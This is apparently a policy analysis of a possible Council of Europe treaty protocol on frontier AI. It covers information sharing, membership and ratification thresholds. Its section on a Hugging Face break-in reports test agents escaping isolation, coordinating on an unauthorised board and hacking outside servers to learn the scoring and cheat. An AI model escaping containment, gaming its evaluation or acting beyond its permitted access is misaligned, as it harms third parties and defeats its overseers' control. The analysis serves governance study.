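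Negotiators could also prohibit a type of AI, as the cloning protocol prohibits a technique. PACE's proposed moratorium on super AI is an example. The cloning protocol defines a clone by the genes in its cell nuclei, but no comparable test exists for super AI. The terminology has also become confusing. Bello notes that a US executive order of September 2026 uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that "artificial intelligence" already covered. A moratorium on superintelligence that used this definition would apply to all AI, including spam filters.

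Prohibited acts are easier to define if they concern procedure. A court can establish much more easily whether a company ran a required test or obeyed an order to stop than whether its model was too intelligent.

This version would be longer than the First Protocol because the AI convention has no investigative powers or rules on extradition or mutual assistance to borrow. The drafters would have to write their own or refer to other treaties.

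### A protocol that connects authorities and companies

A protocol modelled on the 2022 one would concentrate on getting information to the governments that need it. Each party would name a contact point available around the clock. Parties could give this role to the independent oversight body that the AI convention already requires.

An authority in one state could directly ask a developer in another for basic facts, such as whether it has trained a model above the threshold, which safety tests it has run and whether it has had a particular kind of incident. If the developer refused, the authority could turn to the developer's government, which would have to compel an answer within a fixed time. These steps follow the two routes for obtaining subscriber information in the Second Protocol. In an emergency, contact points could exchange information immediately and do the paperwork afterwards.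 Authorities could also form joint investigation teams.

The protocol would need stricter rules for some information. A description of how a model broke into a computer could help criminals do the same, and a stolen copy of the model would be more dangerous. The protocol could exclude model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from all requests and require that technical details of attacks be sent only through governments.

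A protocol that only covers information sharing has a serious weakness, because governments can share only what developers have collected, and a company with no duty to test or monitor its models may have little to hand over. The protocol would therefore need to require developers at least to test their models, keep logs and report incidents. With those duties, it is the better starting point, because governments can agree to exchange facts about frontier models before they agree on which models are too dangerous to build.

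### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a series of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). At least one of the models was a prerelease version, and OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, according to its statement in Common Dreams. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and one another. It had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks.

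Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents got around the isolation and communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and on 11 July agents were able to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat, although early accounts described an attempt to steal the answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests.

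Suppose the AI convention had been in force, the United States had been a party, and some of the servers had been in state B, another party.

The exemption for research on unreleased systems would probably not have protected OpenAI. The company could have argued that it designed the test to be isolated, but the agents reached servers holding other people's private data, so the test could have interfered with those people's rights.

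Even so, the AI convention would have required little of OpenAI. It would not have made the company report the incident by a deadline, admit inspectors or stop the tests. The American government could have relied on voluntary measures for private companies, and a person whose data the agents had exposed might at most have been able to complain to an authority. The convention calls on parties to enable controlled test environments under official supervision, but does not oblige developers to use them.

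A protocol that prohibited conduct would also have made penalties possible. Ordinary hacking laws fit this case badly because the Budapest Convention's offence of illegal access requires intent, and no employee is known to have intended the attack. A new offence of running dangerous tests without adequate containment could have covered it. The prosecution could have cited an earlier, months-long breakout by OpenAI's agents, which The Next Web reported. The defence could have replied that the agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, as the Institute for Law & AI noted. The outcome would have depended on what OpenAI's staff knew before 8 July, and a trial would have come long after the damage.

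The co-operation version would have been more useful in the days after the attack. Hugging Face had traces of the intruder but did not know who it was, and OpenAI had not connected its agents' transcripts to the attack. State B's contact point could have sent the traces to its counterparts in the other parties, and they would have asked every developer running cybersecurity tests to check its logs. OpenAI might then have identified its agents sooner. A joint team could later have examined the earlier breakout and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, both of which the voluntary investigation left out.

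Neither version's reporting deadlines would have prevented the break-in. The agents took control of Hugging Face's servers less than three days after the first message on their board, and OpenAI could not have reported an attack it had not noticed. To prevent a similar incident, a protocol would have to require developers to monitor tests of dangerous abilities while they run, and to stop a test as soon as the model leaves its test environment.

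## Would the states where frontier AI is built join such a protocol?

The United States and China, the two states that matter most, probably would not join soon. The American government rejects global governance of AI, and China took no part in the Council of Europe's AI convention. The EU could join most easily, and the United Kingdom might follow. A protocol with those members could do some good on reporting and testing, but it could not reliably limit what developers build.

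### Where the developers and the computers are

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), President Trump's science adviser called America "the home of the frontier companies and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers run the largest data centres). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are all American, as is Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Their main rivals, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are Chinese. Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned. The EU's best-known developer is Mistral, in France.

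Computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, so these shares are rough.

American export controls limit China's supply of chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence in November 2026 was the H200, from the company's second tier. The US Commerce Department had just tightened the controls, including for data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Such rentals let a developer train a model outside its own country. A protocol would therefore have to specify whether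 its duties apply where the company is based, where the computers are, or both.

### Who could join

If only parties to the AI convention could join the protocol, as the Council of Europe's model clauses provide, the four would start from different positions:

| | Position under the AI convention | What it would have to do first |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Ratified in May 2026 | Nothing, if the protocol is open to it |
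| United Kingdom | Signed in September 2024 | Ratify the convention |
| United States | Signed in September 2024 | Ratify the convention, normally with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate |
| China | Has not signed | Obtain an invitation to accede, which needs every party's consent |

China could receive an invitation only after the convention enters into force. The EU or any other party could then block it.

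The model clauses are not binding, so drafters could open the protocol to states that have only signed the convention. Two protocols to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child have this rule, and the United States ratified both in 2002, although it has never ratified that convention. The same rule would let the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan accept duties on frontier safety without first ratifying a human-rights treaty. The protocol would then need its own definitions and institutions, because some of its parties would not be bound by the convention.

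### What the four governments want

The American government objects more to international rules than to oversight at home. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) includes "the rejection of global governance" in Kratsios's message in India that February. In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that provides for internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the accord's message to the companies was to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Washington might eventually make audits compulsory and still refuse to let an international body check them.

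Yet the administration and China have agreed on some of what a co-operation protocol would do. During President Xi Jinping's visit in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent later said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

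According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That rule would be hard to include in a Council of Europe protocol, because the organisation's statute excludes national defence. A bilateral understanding between the United States and China can cover more subjects than the protocol could, and it doesn't require either country to admit foreign inspectors.

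China has supported international AI institutions. In 2023 it backed discussions at the United Nations on creating one. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). China has also called its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). None of this suggests that China wants to join a European treaty that is built on democracy and human rights and that it had no part in writing.

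The British position is less clear. Hoxtell groups the United Kingdom with the United States as favouring light regulation and putting economic growth and national security first. But the governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 the government declined to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, partly because it said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. A protocol with specific duties could address that complaint. Britain also has a government institute that tests frontier models, so it would have results to share and would benefit from access to models developed elsewhere.

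The EU is the most willing of the four, but it has not committed to regulating unreleased models. When it ratified the AI convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, according to Overheid.nl, but it did not mention developing them. Hoxtell found that officials in the negotiations were widely reluctant to accept binding duties on research beyond their existing policies, which in the EU's case meant the AI Act. The European Commission would need a new mandate from member governments to negotiate a protocol, and those governments might resist duties beyond those in the Act.

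### The case for starting with willing states

Governments that want common rules would not have to wait for a different American administration. Norway, Switzerland and the EU, for example, could agree on how developers should report incidents and begin comparing results. The first states to ratify the AI convention will also help decide how much each government must disclose, because the procedures of its Conference of the Parties will be settled only after it enters into force. Hoxtell suggests that other states may then join to have a say in such decisions.

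Early members could also misuse this advantage by setting disclosure rules that suit only themselves, which may put off the states whose membership they most need. A protocol could reduce this problem by setting a modest minimum for disclosure and letting willing governments publish more.

The Council of Europe already has a secretariat, legal staff and committees with expertise on digital policy, so governments would not have to create an organisation before agreeing on rules. It also trains officials, and in June 2025 about 100 participants from 30 countries attended a course on HUDERIA, its method for assessing AI's effects on human rights. But HUDERIA was not designed to test whether a model can break into computers or help someone make a weapon. Hoxtell also reports that the organisation has budget constraints, which Russia's expulsion made worse, and that future funding for the training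 is uncertain. Parties to a frontier protocol would probably have to pay for its technical work separately.

Non-members can also join. By late 2025, Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea had expressed interest in becoming observers to the Council of Europe's AI committee. South Korea would be especially useful because its companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Observers have no treaty obligations, though, and a government interested in general principles may still refuse to let inspectors into a company.

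A small group of states might also write rules that others copy. Many states have modelled their computer-crime laws on the Budapest Convention without joining it, and a common form for reporting AI incidents could spread in the same way. Copying would do less for a limit on training, because even if 50 countries without a frontier developer passed the same limit, no existing project would have to stop. Their laws would still matter if a developer later moved there or rented their data centres.

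### The case against the Council of Europe route

A protocol binds only the states that join it, and the governments most worried about AI are mostly not the ones whose companies build it. Any other treaty, including a new global one, would have the same defect. The EU has some influence over foreign companies because the AI Act applies to models sold in the EU, wherever they were developed. If the EU made the protocol's duties a condition of sale, American developers selling there would have to meet them even if the United States did not join. The condition would not cover a model that a company in California used only internally.

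The AI convention's slow progress is a more immediate weakness. It has one ratification, and a protocol cannot bring more if governments see both treaties as low priorities. Supporters can point out that the cloning protocol opened for signature before its parent convention was in force, and Hoxtell expects the AI convention to get enough ratifications. Letting signatories join the protocol without first ratifying the convention would make it still less dependent on the convention's progress. But a government that has not ratified a convention of broad principles is unlikely to move quickly to join a protocol with inspections.

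The Council of Europe has inspection experience both within and outside its human-rights work, which could answer critics who doubt that a human-rights organisation can inspect a frontier developer. Its European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare sets standards for medicines and inspects factories that make their ingredients, including factories in Asia. A manufacturer that wants the Directorate's certificate has to accept these inspections and can lose the certificate if it fails one. The Council's anti-torture committee can visit prisons and police stations without needing permission for each visit.

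These bodies show that the organisation can run inspections and obtain access, but they do not supply people who can test a model for dangerous abilities. Those people would have to come from national AI institutes, and the institutes with the most access to models are in countries where developers are based. Without Britain or the United States, the protocol's inspectors would have less expertise to draw on.

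Finally, drafting is slow, though the Council of Europe's AI treaty took longer than the drafting itself required. The Council set up its first AI committee in September 2019, and that committee outlined the treaty's main elements in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text was not final until March 2024. European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022. Negotiations began in earnest the following spring and took about a year.

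A protocol could be drafted as quickly if governments agreed on its purpose, but they would still need time to ratify it. This is another reason to keep the technical details in an annex that the parties can change. Even so, only national law or the companies could deal with dangers that appear before the protocol takes effect.

### Does one missing state ruin the protocol?

A cybercrime protocol becomes useful as soon as two states have joined. If Japan and Serbia agree to answer each other's requests for evidence, they can benefit even if Russia stays out. A limit on dangerous AI may work differently. If the aim is that nobody builds a certain kind of system, four states can stop their developers and still fail because a fifth lets its own continue.

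In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, propose strict limits on AI development. The United States and China would lead a group of states that would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. The plan would make little sense if only one of the two joined, because that country's developers would stop while the other's carried on.

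But some safety rules can reduce risk even if not every state joins. Suppose three states each have one frontier developer, and each developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster by losing control of a model during testing. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 3% a year. If two of the states join a protocol whose containment rules cut their developers' risk to 0.1% each, the total falls to about 1.2%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the third state's developer, but the protocol has still removed more than half of the original risk.

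The result changes if the protocol pushes work into the third state. The developer there might attract staff and investment from the other two, or skip precautions to take advantage of their slower pace. If its annual risk rose from 1% to 3%, the total risk would be about 3.2%, slightly worse than with no protocol. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the argument depends on how much risk shifts to the third state. Developers have little reason to move to avoid a rule that is easy to comply with, such as monitoring dangerous tests while they run, but much more reason to move to avoid a long halt.

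Reporting duties can help even if only two states accept them. If a model escapes its test environment in one country and attacks computers in another, an early warning helps the victims whether or not a third country has joined. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is based on the same reasoning. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders' September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

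Evaluation is similar. If Britain tests a model and gives Canada the results, Canada can prepare for the model's release without repeating the tests. A small group could also agree on test methods so that its members can rely on one another's findings.

These benefits still depend on who joins. Five states without a frontier developer could report attacks on their own networks, but they would know little about unreleased models. Direct orders under the Second Protocol have a milder version of this problem, because their usefulness depends heavily on whether the United States accepts them. An AI protocol would therefore differ most from the Second Protocol if it banned or limited training, differ less if it set containment rules, and resemble it quite closely if it covered information sharing.

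### Any five states, or the states that matter?

The drafters would have to decide how many states must ratify before the protocol takes effect, and which ones. Under the Council of Europe's usual rule, any five will do if at least three are members. Other treaties have stricter conditions:

| Treaty | Condition for entering into force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | All 44 states on a list of those with nuclear technology | Not in force; the United States and China are among those that have not ratified |
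| Kyoto Protocol on climate change (1997) | 55 parties, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force in 2005 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | 55 parties with 55% of global greenhouse-gas emissions | In force in 2016 |

A frontier protocol could likewise name the states that must join, or require its parties to have a certain share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that the United States has 70% of that power, China 15%, the EU 5%, the United Kingdom 3% and everyone else 7%.

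Under the usual rule, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay could bring the protocol into force by themselves. Together they might have 1% of the computing power and no leading developer. If the protocol limited the training of frontier models, it would be legally binding but would apply to almost no such training.

If the parties also had to have 60% of computing power, the five states' ratifications would no longer be enough to bring an empty treaty into force. But if every state except the United States ratified, they would together have only 30%, so the American government could block the protocol for all of them by not ratifying. It could also demand an exemption for research inside companies in return for ratifying.

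A state has a veto whenever the threshold is higher than the share held by everyone else combined. The effect of the rule therefore depends heavily on the number chosen:

| Share of computing power required | Can the United States block alone? | Can China block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| 20% | No | No |
| 60% | Yes | No |
| 90% | Yes | Yes |

The 20% threshold would avoid an empty treaty by requiring at least one of the United States and China to join, since all other countries together reach only 15%. Neither could stop the other from bringing the protocol into force, but a limit that bound only one of them could still fail.

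The Kyoto Protocol shows how the veto works in practice. The United States, which had about 36% of the relevant emissions, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Without the United States or Russia, which had about 17%, the other industrialised countries could reach only 47%, so the treaty could not enter into force unless Russia joined. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

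Computing power would be harder to count than emissions were. An American company's data centre in Norway could count towards either country's share, and governments may keep the size of some facilities secret. Shares also change quickly as companies build new data centres. The drafters could use figures from a fixed date, as the Kyoto Protocol did with 1990 emissions, but a state might soon hold a veto despite no longer having much of the world's computing power.

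A better design would let different duties take effect under different conditions. Reporting, evaluation and joint inspections could begin after five ratifications, because a small group can benefit from them. Any limit on training could wait until both the United States and China had joined. Either government could then block the limit by staying out, but could not stop the other duties from taking effect.

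The drafters could also let states waive the stricter condition for themselves. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, allowed this, and it took effect among the states that waived the condition long before the last country in the region ratified. A similar clause would let a few governments accept a limit early, knowing that others were still free to exceed it.

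Whatever condition the drafters choose for bringing a training limit into force has to keep applying afterwards. If the United States joined, brought the limit into force and later withdrew, the remaining parties would still have to restrict their own developers. The protocol could prevent this by automatically suspending the limit, but not the reporting duties, when a required state leaves.
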